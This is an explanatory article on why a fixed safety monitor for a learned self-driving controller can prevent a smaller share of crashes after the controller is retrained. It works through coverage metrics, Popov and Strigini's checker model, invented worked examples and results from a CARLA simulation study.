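# Why safety monitors for self-driving controllers can miss more failures when the controller improves

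## What a safety monitor does and how its misses are counted

A safety monitor is a subsystem of an automated vehicle that watches for danger independently of the controller, the component that drives, and brakes or takes other emergency action when it detects danger. In many self-driving cars the controller is wholly or partly a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour through training instead of following rules written by engineers. Developers retrain these networks often. A retrained controller may crash less often but in different situations, while the monitor stays the same, so the share of crashes that the monitor prevents can change. Researchers have shown in simulation that this share can fall as the controller improves, but not that it usually does.

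### The controller and the monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car of this kind. A single neural network turned sensor data directly into driving commands. A separate safety monitor, which used no machine learning, read data from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. If the car comes up behind a stationary van and the network does not brake, the monitor compares two consecutive LiDAR scans to detect the van and estimate how fast the gap is closing. It then calculates the distance the car needs to stop and triggers emergency braking when the gap shrinks to that distance. The monitor does not consider why the network failed. The network produces no intermediate results for it to check, so it can only react to what the car is about to do.

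Engineers keep the monitor simple so that they can verify it. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) reports that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. A driving network is even harder to verify, because nobody can write down exactly what it should output for every scene. Verifying a short program that compares a distance with a stopping distance is feasible. The Boeing 777 similarly runs a complex flight controller next to a simpler one, based on the control laws of the 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the older design.

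The separate sensor guards against a shared cause of failure. If the controller and the monitor relied on one camera, low sun could blind both at once. For this reason, *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives its safety supervisor its own sensors. The supervisor is a simpler back-up channel that takes over when the main driving system fails.

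Jackson and colleagues argue, however, that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be easy to verify, free of false alarms and sensitive to the ordinary range of hazards all at once. For example, LiDAR picks up snowflakes, so a monitor that brakes for any close reflection will stop the car on an empty road when it snows. If the monitor ignores sparse reflections to avoid this, it may let the car hit a motorcycle. Software that could tell snow from a motorcycle would prevent both errors, but it would make the monitor hard to verify again. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that a simple laser signal does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow a little. A simple monitor's failures therefore tend to be concentrated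 in particular kinds of hazard.

### Counting crashes, misses and false alarms

Misses are counted among controller crashes, which are crashes that would happen without the monitor. Once the monitor intervenes on a real road, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed, but in a simulator researchers can repeat the trip with the monitor switched off. Coverage is the share of controller crashes that the monitor prevents, and the miss rate is one minus coverage. A false alarm is an alert when no intervention was needed.

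The following counts are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Event in 1,000 km of simulated driving | Count |
|---|---|
| Controller crashes | 50 |
| Controller crashes that the monitor prevents | 40 |
| Controller crashes that the monitor does not prevent | 10 |
| False alarms | 25 |

Coverage is 40/50, or 80 per cent, and the miss rate is 20 per cent. The controller crash rate is 50 per 1,000 km, or 0.05 per kilometre. The vehicle crash rate, which is the rate with the monitor active, is 0.01 per kilometre:

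$$\text{vehicle crash rate} = \text{controller crash rate} \times \text{miss rate} = 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01$$

This equation holds only if the monitor causes no crashes itself. A real monitor can cause one, because a car that brakes hard on a false alarm may get hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues describe such collisions as frequent in the road testing of some autonomous vehicles. If two of the 25 false alarms caused such a collision, the car would crash 12 times in 1,000 km, while coverage would stay at 80 per cent.

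False alarms also need their own denominator. Terrosi and colleagues divide them by the number of simulation steps in which the car was safe. Their simulator runs ten steps per second, so a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent comes to about three alerted steps in every minute of safe driving. Coverage has a much smaller denominator, since a simulated trip contains at most one crash. Comparing a 0.5 per cent false alarm rate with a 20 per cent miss rate therefore means little until both refer to the same stretch of driving.

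### Late detection, and frames against crashes

A monitor misses a crash if it fails to detect the obstacle, or if it detects the obstacle but brakes too late to avoid hitting it. Both kinds of miss count against coverage, but a test that only records alerts will not reveal the second kind.

In *EvoEye*, for example, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested several monitors on recordings of a simulated car crossing an unprotected intersection, where 99 of the 132 test scenarios ended in a collision. One monitor used time to collision, a simple estimate of how soon the car will hit something at present speeds. With its threshold set for a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent, it raised an alert in all 99 collision scenarios, but only 1.1 seconds before impact. Another monitor, a neural network trained to flag unusual signals inside the driving software, gave 3.7 seconds of warning but missed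 17 of the collisions. Which monitor would prevent more crashes depends on speed, brakes and road surface. At 50 km/h a car covers about 15 metres in 1.1 seconds. Terrosi and colleagues, whose simulated car could reach that speed, allowed two seconds for detection and braking together. Cheng and colleagues scored warnings and did not let the monitors brake, so the first monitor's 100 per cent is a detection rate, and its coverage could be well below that.

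The car's own software can also override a timely alert. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road. A monitor based on safe-distance rules requested braking, but the component that chooses between competing plans scored the controller's original plan higher, and the car drove on. Braking later did not prevent the collisions. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models risk at road intersections and gives late detection its own parameter. It assumes that the driving policy fails at twice the rate after a late detection as after a timely one. The model is right to separate the two cases, since a yes-or-no record of detection would treat them as the same.

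A monitor's apparent miss rate also depends on whether researchers score each video frame (or time step) or each crash. Cheng and colleagues did both. They labelled every frame in the three seconds before a collision as unsafe, and the time-to-collision monitor flagged only 35 per cent of those frames. It scored 100 per cent per scenario, because one flagged frame counted as a detection. The two results are roughly consistent, because an alert that starts 1.1 seconds before impact covers a little over a third of a three-second window.

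Scoring per scenario can also overstate a monitor's performance. In a highway test with 25 collisions, Cheng and colleagues found that a monitor built on safe-distance rules got credit for three of them even though all its alerts fell outside the three-second window. Its frame-level score was zero. An alert should count only if it comes when it could have prevented that particular crash.

Frame counts mislead in another way for false alarms, as *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. The prediction windows of neighbouring frames overlap, so one confusing situation produces a run of false alarms, and one real hazard produces a run of correct ones. The paper therefore groups alarms into events and compares monitors at fixed rates of 0.5, 1 or 2 false-alarm events per minute. These rates are far higher than any passenger would accept,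 but the validation data contain only 50 minutes of driving, which is too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A miss rate counts all crashes equally and ignores what the monitor does when no crash is coming. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three broader measures. It defines them for monitors of perception models, the part of a driving system that interprets sensor data, but the definitions also work for a whole controller.

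Call the monitored model $f$, the monitor $m$, and a hypothetical model that never errs $f^*$. Every state of the car and its surroundings gets a safety score and a mission score, the mission being, for instance, to keep moving towards the destination. The safety return $R^S$ of a prediction is the sum of the safety scores of all the states that follow it, and the mission return $R^M$ is the same sum for mission scores. Averaging over the inputs that the car meets in operation then gives:

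$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\right]$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\right]$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\right]$$

Safety gain is the amount of danger that the monitor removes. It is higher for a monitor that prevents 40 crashes than for one that prevents four, even if both have a coverage of 80 per cent. Unlike coverage, it can also be negative. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a drone making an emergency landing, where a monitor that rejects a good site may leave only worse ones.

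Residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place. It is calculated from safety scores rather than a count of misses, so it can reflect severity. A bump against a fence at 10 km/h and a collision with a group of pedestrians at 50 km/h each count as one miss, but an evaluator can give them very different safety scores. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total danger that the unmonitored model creates. If all the model's errors are equally bad, residual hazard divided by the model's error rate is the ordinary false-negative rate.

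Availability cost is the progress the car loses because of the monitor. Without a measure like this, a monitor that never lets the car move would rank best, because its miss rate is zero.

Guérin and colleagues tried the measures on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector, a monitor and an emergency brake. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in each of 53 runs, most of them with some artificial fault in the camera image, such as smoke or sun flare. The authors first scored the monitor on whether it caught errors of the pedestrian detector:

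| What the evaluation scores | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor missed about a quarter of the danger from detector errors (0.060 out of 0.247), and the car lost little driving time. On accidents it missed half the danger, and the car lost 80 per cent of its driving time. Both accident figures are imprecise because accidents occurred in only about eight runs (15 per cent), and because the simulation ended each run at the first emergency stop, so a single false alarm removed all the driving that would have followed. The gap between the two rows is still a good reason not to rely on a monitor's score on perception errors as a guide to the crashes it will prevent. Later researchers have used the same measures, for example to assess a monitor for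 driving perception in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025).

### The multiplication shortcut

All these measurements take a lot of testing, and the amount becomes impractical for a car that is nearly safe enough to sell. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that autonomous cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Any change to the software invalidates the evidence, and developers of neural networks change their software frequently.

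With the equation for the vehicle crash rate, it seems that testers can measure the monitor's coverage once, measure the crash rate of each new controller, and multiply. Suppose a controller would crash once in 10,000 km and the monitor misses one crash in 100. The car then crashes once in a million kilometres, so testers who want to see ten such crashes have to drive about ten million kilometres. Measuring the two factors separately requires far less driving. Testers can observe ten controller crashes in about 100,000 km, and about ten misses in a simulator that stages 1,000 controller crashes. After retraining the controller, they repeat only the 100,000 km and reuse the coverage figure, because the monitor has not changed.

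Terrosi and colleagues describe this reasoning in order to reject it. It assumes that coverage stays the same when the controller changes, but coverage depends on both the monitor and the hazards that a given controller produces. Guérin and colleagues similarly warn that their own measures are valid only for the specific model and operating conditions in the evaluation. In the invented example above, suppose a retrained controller has 20 controller crashes in 1,000 km where the old one had 50. If coverage stayed at 80 per cent, the car would crash four times. If the monitor prevented only ten of the 20, the car would crash ten times, as often as before the retraining.

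## The mathematical model of how the miss rate depends on the controller

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) gives a general mathematical model of how coverage depends on the controller. The model describes any system in which a primary component does the work and a checker raises an alarm when it detects an error in the result. Terrosi and colleagues later applied it to driving, where the controller is the primary component and the safety monitor is the checker.

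Earlier research had concentrated on systems in which several teams write the same program independently and the system compares the results. Experiments and theory had both shown that engineers cannot assume such programs fail independently. Popov and Strigini adapted the existing model to checkers and concluded that the benefit of a checker is just as hard to assess. Few people had raised the same doubt about checkers. A checker is usually simpler than the primary and does a different job, so it seemed reasonable to expect their errors to be largely unrelated.

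### Demands, outputs and gaps in the checker

A demand is everything that determines what the primary should do on one occasion, including its inputs and whatever it has stored from earlier. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) also includes the course of events over time, so a single demand can be a whole encounter on the road, such as a child running out from behind a van while the car approaches at 40 km/h in the rain. Nobody could list all the demands a car might meet, but the model does not require such a list. A program without random elements always responds to the same demand in the same way, so its failures look random only because nobody knows which demand will come next.

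Popov and Strigini's example is a program that calculates the sine of a number $x$. The specification allows an error of up to 5 per cent and no result above 1. A simple checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1. It also raises one if the result exceeds $x$ by more than a small margin, because the sine of a positive number is never larger than the number. Both rules are sound and need little computation, but neither catches a result that is much too low. The checker's coverage would be 100 per cent for a faulty program whose only errors were results above 1, but zero for a new version that erred only on the low side.

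Popov and Strigini call this a partial checker, because its specification leaves some errors uncovered. The specification of a complete checker requires an alarm for every wrong output and for no correct one. Complete checkers exist for some tasks. For instance, a program can check a square root by squaring it and comparing the result with the original number. A complete checker misses errors only if its builders made a mistake, while a partial checker also misses errors when it works as intended.

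Safety monitors for cars are generally partial because of the conflict that Jackson and colleagues see between three properties. They define them as follows:

- It should be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It should be tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the controller's proposed action would be unsafe.
- It should be sensitive, meaning that it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions. Softening a collision that it could have prevented is not enough.

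A monitor can have any two of the three properties (verifiable, sensitive and tolerant) without the third. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. Monitors based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances and right of way, can be tolerant and sensitive, but they rely on the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify. The automatic emergency braking in many ordinary cars uses radar and may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it is not fully sensitive.

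The gap in a verifiable monitor can be obvious from a number in its specification. For example, a monitor might tolerate snow by braking only when at least 10 per cent of the LiDAR points come from within a critical distance. It would then ignore a motorcycle within that distance if fewer than 10 per cent of the points came from there. Jackson and colleagues consider such gaps hard to avoid, but they do not prove that no monitor could have all three properties.

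In their own solution, the controller has to submit selected LiDAR points as evidence that its next action is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence. The monitor in their model car had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its software libraries. The check only rules out obstacles that exceed both a minimum width and a minimum height, so it could miss a tall, thin pole. The design also needs a controller that can provide such evidence, which a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands does not readily do.

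Other verified monitors have similar limits. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) established strict bounds on what an existing LiDAR algorithm can detect, and reported that nobody had yet done such an analysis for neural networks. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses a model of this kind to calculate how far away a LiDAR-based safety layer can detect an obstacle, and from that a speed at which the car can always stop in time. The guarantee covers only failures to notice that an obstacle exists, not other perception faults, such as noticing a car but misjudging its speed. If retraining removed most of the failures to notice obstacles but few of the other faults, the guarantee would apply to a smaller share of the controller's remaining failures.

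### Coverage as a weighted average

The model keeps score of the controller and the monitor separately. Call the controller $\pi$, the demand $x$ and the controller's output $O(\pi,x)$. The controller's score is 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not:

$$\omega(\pi,x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } O(\pi,x) \text{ is acceptable for } x\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Before development is finished, nobody knows exactly which controller will come out of it. Popov and Strigini therefore treat development as a random draw from all the controllers that it could produce, with probability $M(\pi)$ for each. This fits neural networks well, since two training runs with different random starting values usually give different networks. The difficulty of a demand is the probability that a controller drawn in this way fails on it:

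$$\theta(x)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi,x)\,M(\pi)$$

For one particular controller, $\theta(x)$ is simply 0 or 1.

The score $\omega_\sigma(x,y)$ of a monitor $\sigma$ depends on the demand $x$ and the controller's output $y$. It is 1 if $y$ is wrong and the monitor fails to catch the error, and 0 otherwise. Popov and Strigini leave false alarms out of the model. In a car, catching an error has to include braking in time, and the same mathematics applies.

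Two more quantities are needed. $Q(x)$ is the probability that demand $x$ comes up, and $L(x,y)$ is the probability that the controller responds to $x$ with output $y$. Coverage is then one minus the probability of an uncaught failure divided by the probability of any failure:

$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{\sum_x Q(x)\sum_y L(x,y)\,\omega_\sigma(x,y)}{\sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)}$$

The monitor itself appears only in $\omega_\sigma$. The factor $L$ comes from the controller, and so does $\theta$. If $C(x)$ is the monitor's coverage of failures on demand $x$, the same formula becomes a weighted average:

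$$\text{coverage}=\sum_x w(x)\,C(x),\qquad w(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,\theta(x)}{\sum_{x'}Q(x')\,\theta(x')}$$

The weight $w(x)$ is the share of the controller's failures that happen on demand $x$. Changing the controller changes the weights, so the average can change even if the monitor stays the same. The values of $C(x)$ can also change, because the new controller may produce a different output when it fails on the same demand.

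In the model, $Q(x)$ describes the environment and does not depend on the controller. On the road this is only approximately true. For instance, if a controller leaves longer gaps to the car in front, other cars may cut in more often, which would change $Q(x)$ and therefore also the weights.

### An example with three types of hazard

The numbers in this example are invented. A monitor mainly watches the lane ahead. It prevents 90 per cent of the crashes with obstacles ahead that would otherwise happen, 60 per cent of those with crossing pedestrians and 20 per cent of those with traffic from the side. These percentages are the monitor's within-type coverage. The table shows how many hazards each of three controllers produces over the same distance, with the number that the monitor misses in brackets. Every hazard would end in a crash without the monitor.

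| Hazard type | Within-type coverage | Old controller | New controller A | New controller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 0.9 | 70 (7) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |
| Crossing pedestrian | 0.6 | 20 (8) | 12 (4.8) | 12 (4.8) |
| Side traffic | 0.2 | 10 (8) | 10 (8) | 25 (20) |
| Total | | 100 (23) | 32 (13.8) | 47 (25.8) |
| Coverage | | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Both new controllers are much safer than the old one without a monitor, and both lower the monitor's coverage. With the monitor active, controller A has 40 per cent fewer crashes than the old controller, while controller B has 12 per cent more.

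A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest values, so coverage in this example could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9, depending on the controller. In the general model, where the monitor may catch all failures of one kind and none of another, Popov and Strigini note that a change of controller or environment could move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. They consider the extremes unlikely. But a coverage figure from one setting is of little use for predicting coverage in another unless there is some argument for how much the two could differ.

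Coverage stays the same if every type of hazard shrinks in proportion. A controller that produced 35, 10 and 5 hazards would leave it at 0.77, with 11.5 misses. Popov and Strigini describe a case in which engineers can reasonably expect this. To find out how well a computer copes with errors from cosmic rays, researchers can expose it to stronger radiation than normal, with the same mix of particles and the same spatial distribution. Faults then occur more often, but nothing suggests that the checkers would catch a different share of them. The coverage estimated this way should also apply in normal use, as long as the system has time to recover from each fault before the next one arrives.

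Neither retraining a controller nor deliberately inserting faults into it to see what the monitor catches gives a comparable reason to expect equal proportions. Popov and Strigini discuss fault insertion for ordinary software, where testers add artificial faults and count how many the checkers detect. A checker's chance of catching an artificial fault may be unrelated to its chance of catching the faults already in the program. The practice is good for finding defects in a checker, but a coverage figure obtained this way needs its own justification.

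### Why averaging over classes of demand can mislead

When testers estimate a monitor's coverage in each class of demands and average the results, the correct weight for each class is how often the controller fails in it. Testers often use how often the class occurs on the road instead.

Popov and Strigini's equation 11 gives the size of the error. Let $X$ be a demand drawn at random from $Q$. An undetected failure requires the controller to fail and the monitor to miss the failure, so its probability is the average of $\theta(X)(1-C(X))$. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. This gives:

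$$P(\text{undetected failure})=P(\text{controller fails})\times\left(1-\bar C\right)-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta(X),C(X)\big)$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average that the testers calculated. If the monitor works best on the demands where the controller fails most often, the covariance is positive and the testers overestimate the number of misses. If the monitor works worst on those demands, the covariance is negative and the testers underestimate the number.

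The three controllers in the example show both errors. Suppose that over the chosen distance the car meets 1,000 situations of each type. The old controller then fails in 7 per cent of the situations with an obstacle ahead, 2 per cent of those with crossing pedestrians and 1 per cent of those with side traffic. The types are equally common, so the testers' average coverage is $(0.9+0.6+0.2)/3$, or about 0.57, for every controller.

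| | Old controller | New controller A | New controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller crashes | 100 | 32 | 47 |
| Misses estimated from average coverage | 43.3 | 13.9 | 20.4 |
| Actual misses | 23 | 13.8 | 25.8 |

The estimate is nearly twice the true figure for the old controller and about a fifth too low for controller B. It is almost exactly right for controller A, but only because A happens to fail about equally often in each type of situation. The testers would also expect controller B to halve the number of crashes, when it actually increases that number.

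Popov and Strigini stress that the sign of the covariance is unknown in practice, so the average is not even a safe upper or lower limit. To learn the sign, testers would have to know which situations the controller fails in and how well the monitor detects those failures. They could then calculate the correct weighted average and would not need the shortcut.

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) models accidents by assuming that the car overlooks each new hazard with a fixed probability. It uses recordings of German motorway traffic to estimate how often hazards arise and how long they last. The paper acknowledges that overlooked hazards may be a separate category that is harder to recognise and perhaps differs in duration, but does not explore this possibility. The model can show how much safety depends on the miss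 probability, but it cannot predict how retraining the controller changes that probability, so its users would have to supply a new value for every new controller.

### Removing easy failures and adding new ones

The two new controllers in the example differ only in how many side-traffic hazards they produce. Controller A produces as many as the old controller, and controller B produces more. This difference determines whether the car becomes less safe.

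Let $n_i$ be the number of hazards of type $i$ and $c_i$ the within-type coverage. The total number of hazards is $N=\sum_i n_i$, and the number missed is:

$$M=\sum_i n_i\,(1-c_i)$$

If the $c_i$ stay fixed and no $n_i$ increases, no term in this sum can grow, so $M$ cannot grow either. The miss rate $M/N$ can still rise. Removing $k$ hazards of type $i$ changes it to:

$$\frac{M-k(1-c_i)}{N-k}$$

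The new miss rate is higher than the old one whenever $1-c_i$ is below the old miss rate, that is, whenever the monitor catches a larger share of this type of hazard than of the controller's hazards overall. Controller A removes 60 hazards that the monitor was good at catching and eight that it was less good at catching. The miss rate rises from 23 to 43 per cent, but every person who would have been in a crash is at least as safe as before. A fall in coverage alone is therefore not evidence that a car has become more dangerous.

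Whether a type of hazard counts as easy for the monitor depends on the other hazards. With the old controller, the monitor misses 40 per cent of pedestrian hazards and 23 per cent of all hazards, so removing some pedestrian hazards would lower the overall miss rate. With controller A, the overall miss rate is 43 per cent, which is above the rate for pedestrian hazards, so removing more of them would raise it slightly.

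The number of misses can rise only if at least one type of hazard becomes more frequent. Retraining could cause this. Suppose the old controller often failed to brake for stationary vehicles, and controller B has learned to steer around them. This removes 60 hazards ahead of the car. If one in four of these manoeuvres takes the car into the path of traffic in the next lane, side-traffic hazards rise by 15, from 10 to 25. Total hazards fall by 45, but misses rise by six, because the monitor missed only six of the 60 removed hazards and misses 12 of the 15 new ones.

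An increase in one type of hazard does not necessarily make the monitor miss more in total, because improvements in other types may outweigh it. With controller B's other numbers unchanged, side-traffic hazards would have to rise above 21.5 before the monitor missed more than the 23 it missed with the old controller. At 20, the car would still be safer than with the old controller.

All of this assumes that within-type coverage stays fixed, which is safe if the types are very narrow. Popov and Strigini's model divides events by exact demand and exact fault, so the monitor either catches a given failure or does not. With broad types such as "crossing pedestrian", the assumption may fail. A retrained controller might stop hitting pedestrians in daylight but continue to hit them at night, and the monitor's coverage of the remaining crashes could be better or worse than 60 per cent. The monitor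 can then miss more crashes even though no broad type has become more frequent. With narrower types, the same change would appear as an increase in a particular kind of pedestrian hazard.

### When a better controller makes the car less safe

The vehicle crash rate is the controller crash rate $r$ multiplied by the miss rate $m$, as long as the monitor causes no crashes itself. A new controller therefore makes the car less safe if:

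$$r_{\text{new}}\,m_{\text{new}}>r_{\text{old}}\,m_{\text{old}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{m_{\text{old}}}>\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}$$

The car becomes less safe if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the controller crash rate shrinks. With controller A, the miss rate grows by a factor of 1.9 and the controller crash rate shrinks by a factor of 3.1, so the car is safer. With controller B, the factors are 2.4 and 2.1, so the car is less safe. Some pairs of controllers in the simulations of Terrosi and colleagues met this condition.

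The condition also shows when retraining cannot make the car less safe. A miss rate cannot exceed 1, so it can grow by a factor of at most $1/m_{\text{old}}$. In the example, this is $1/0.23$, or about 4.3. If retraining cut controller crashes by more than this factor, the car would be safer even if the monitor missed every remaining crash, because the new controller would crash less often without a monitor than the old one did with it.

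This guarantee is harder to obtain with a good monitor. If a monitor misses one crash in 100, its miss rate could grow a hundredfold, so the controller crash rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 100 to guarantee that the car crashes less often. Such a large rise in the miss rate is hard to imagine, but a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would cancel out a halving of the controller crash rate. In a test with 100 controller crashes, the difference between one miss and two could easily be due to chance.

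The monitor can also make the car less safe by causing crashes. If $s$ is the rate of such crashes, the vehicle crash rate becomes $rm+s$. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger emergency braking by the monitor. The controller's own crash rate could then fall and coverage could stay the same, while more drivers hit the car from behind, raising $s$. Their experiment did not include such crashes.

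### The condition for a guaranteed improvement

According to Popov and Strigini, the only kind of change to the primary that is certain in advance to help is one that corrects its behaviour on some demands without causing a failure on any demand it used to handle correctly. A bug fix may not meet this condition. Suppose a programmer removes a fault whose failures the checker always detects, but accidentally introduces one that causes failures less often and that the checker cannot detect. The whole system then fails more often, even though the primary fails less often.

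The rule is stricter than a comparison of totals by type. Controller A produces 12 pedestrian hazards, while the old controller produced 20. It may have corrected eight failures and added none, or corrected 15 and added seven new ones. Both cases give the same total, but only the first satisfies the rule.

Under the definitions in Popov and Strigini's model, the rule is guaranteed to hold only if the monitor also catches every remaining failure that it caught before. The monitor's score depends on the controller's output as well as the demand, so a controller can keep failing on the same demand in a way that the monitor no longer catches. Suppose the old controller drove straight at a parked van and the monitor stopped the car. The new controller swerves at the last moment and hits the corner of the van from an angle that the monitor does not cover. It has not failed on any new demand, but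 the car now crashes where it used to stop. False alarms are another exception to the rule, because the model leaves them out and they can cause crashes even when the controller makes no mistake.

In conventional software, a programmer can sometimes satisfy the rule by changing a few lines. Littlewood and colleagues define a fault as the set of demands that its removal changes from failure to success, which assumes that the repair succeeds and has no side effects. Retraining a neural network changes a very large number of internal values at once, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which demands were affected.

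Improving an image classifier can introduce many new failures. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) compared an old network with a larger replacement trained to recognise twice as many categories. On images from the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.6 to 22.3 per cent. But on 6.1 per cent of those images, the new network was wrong where the old one had been right. It must therefore have corrected the old network's errors on about 9.4 per cent, so it introduced roughly two errors for every three it removed. A training method designed to preserve the old network's correct answers reduced the new errors to between 3.5 and 3.8 per cent.

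These figures are a poor guide to how many new failures a driving controller would have. Ricci and colleagues trained every network from scratch, which tends to produce the most new errors, whereas developers often continue training an existing controller. Mislabeling a photograph is also very different from crashing a car. The figures do show that a network can improve considerably overall and still break the rule on more than a thousand images.

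Testers can search for such cases directly in driving software. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, warn that any update can undermine behaviour that developers had already validated. Their method runs two versions of a driving system through the same simulated scenarios and searches for those in which the update makes the largest difference to safety. It checks whether each version responds as expected when testers alter a scenario in a known way, such as by adding a pedestrian, so it does not need a definition of perfect driving. On InterFuser, a driving system based on neural networks, the method found more distinct and severe differences than simpler searches did. Such a search can show that an update breaks Popov and Strigini's rule by finding one scenario that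 the old version handled and the new one does not, but there are far too many possible scenarios for it to show that an update satisfies the rule.

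## The simulation study that found the effect

Popov and Strigini's model proves that a monitor's coverage can fall when the controller improves, but it does not show whether this happens with a neural network that is learning to drive. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (2021) explains why this matters to anyone who has to show that a car is safe. If developers are 90 per cent confident from the start that their car meets a very strict safety target, partly because a simple and well-verified monitor protects it, they may need only about a quarter of the 275 million test miles they would otherwise need. But if the controller keeps learning after the car goes on sale, they also have to show that the learning does not make the monitor less effective.

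Terrosi and colleagues found no earlier research on how improving a learned controller affects its monitor, so they studied this in simulation. They asked whether a better controller can lower the monitor's coverage, or even make the whole vehicle crash more often. They also asked which features of the training, the surroundings or the monitor contribute to this. They answered the first question but found only hints about the second.

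### The car, the monitor and the trips

The experiment used CARLA 0.8.4, an open-source simulator of city driving built for training and testing self-driving software. Terrosi and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and receives numerical rewards for good results. Their training algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, suits tasks like steering, where an action can take any value on a continuous scale. They saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, at five stages of training, which gave them five controllers, C1 to C5. Higher-numbered controllers had more training but did not always drive better.

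The monitor, a LiDAR-based emergency brake, stayed the same throughout. The authors modelled its sensor on the commercial Velodyne HDL-64E but simplified it because simulating the real sensor takes too much computing power. They adapted part of the obstacle-detection software from a GitHub project, so the monitor was a basic one rather than a carmaker's product.

CARLA's city has 150 predefined locations. Each was the start of one trip, which led through 15 other locations in random order, the last of them being the destination. The authors combined every trip with four traffic levels:

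- default traffic, with 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the city
- twice as many pedestrians
- twice as many vehicles
- twice as many of both

They then ran each combination with four random seeds, numbers that determine the simulator's chance events. This gave 150 × 4 × 4 = 2,400 scenarios, or 600 per traffic level. Each of the five controllers drove every scenario with the monitor off, for a total of 12,000 drives.

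### Replaying each crash with the monitor

Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached the destination. The simulator recorded the starting conditions and every action the controller took. The authors then replayed the drive with the monitor added to see whether the monitor would have prevented that crash.

Suppose a car hits a van 94 seconds into a trip. The monitor runs from the start of the replay, but for the first 92 seconds it cannot brake the car, and any alert it raises counts as a false alarm. After that, an alert makes the car brake. If the car avoids the van, the replay ends and the crash counts as prevented by the monitor. If the car still hits the van, the crash counts as a miss.

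Paired replay counts every controller crash exactly once, as prevented or missed. Repeating the drive with a fully active monitor would not have guaranteed this. A false alarm after 40 seconds would have slowed the car, and the van might have been gone by the time the car reached the spot. The crash would then have disappeared from the results even though the monitor never detected the van.

The two-second limit gave the monitor a fair chance with obstacles straight ahead. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres in two seconds, roughly twice the distance a car needs to stop on a dry road. But an alert 2.5 seconds before the crash counts as a false alarm even if the van triggered it, although the monitor can still prevent the crash if the alert continues. The replay also ends as soon as the car has avoided the crash, so it does not show whether the controller would have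 accelerated into the same van a moment later. Coverage may therefore be somewhat too high for all five controllers.

### Results at five stages of training

At default traffic, the five controllers gave these results:

| Controller | Controller crashes per km | Coverage | Vehicle crashes per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
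| C4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Without a monitor, C5 was by far the safest controller, with one crash every 3.4 km. But the monitor prevented only 57 per cent of C5's crashes, compared with 76 per cent of C2's. C5 crashed 42 per cent less often than C2 without the monitor, but when both had the monitor, C5 was no safer.

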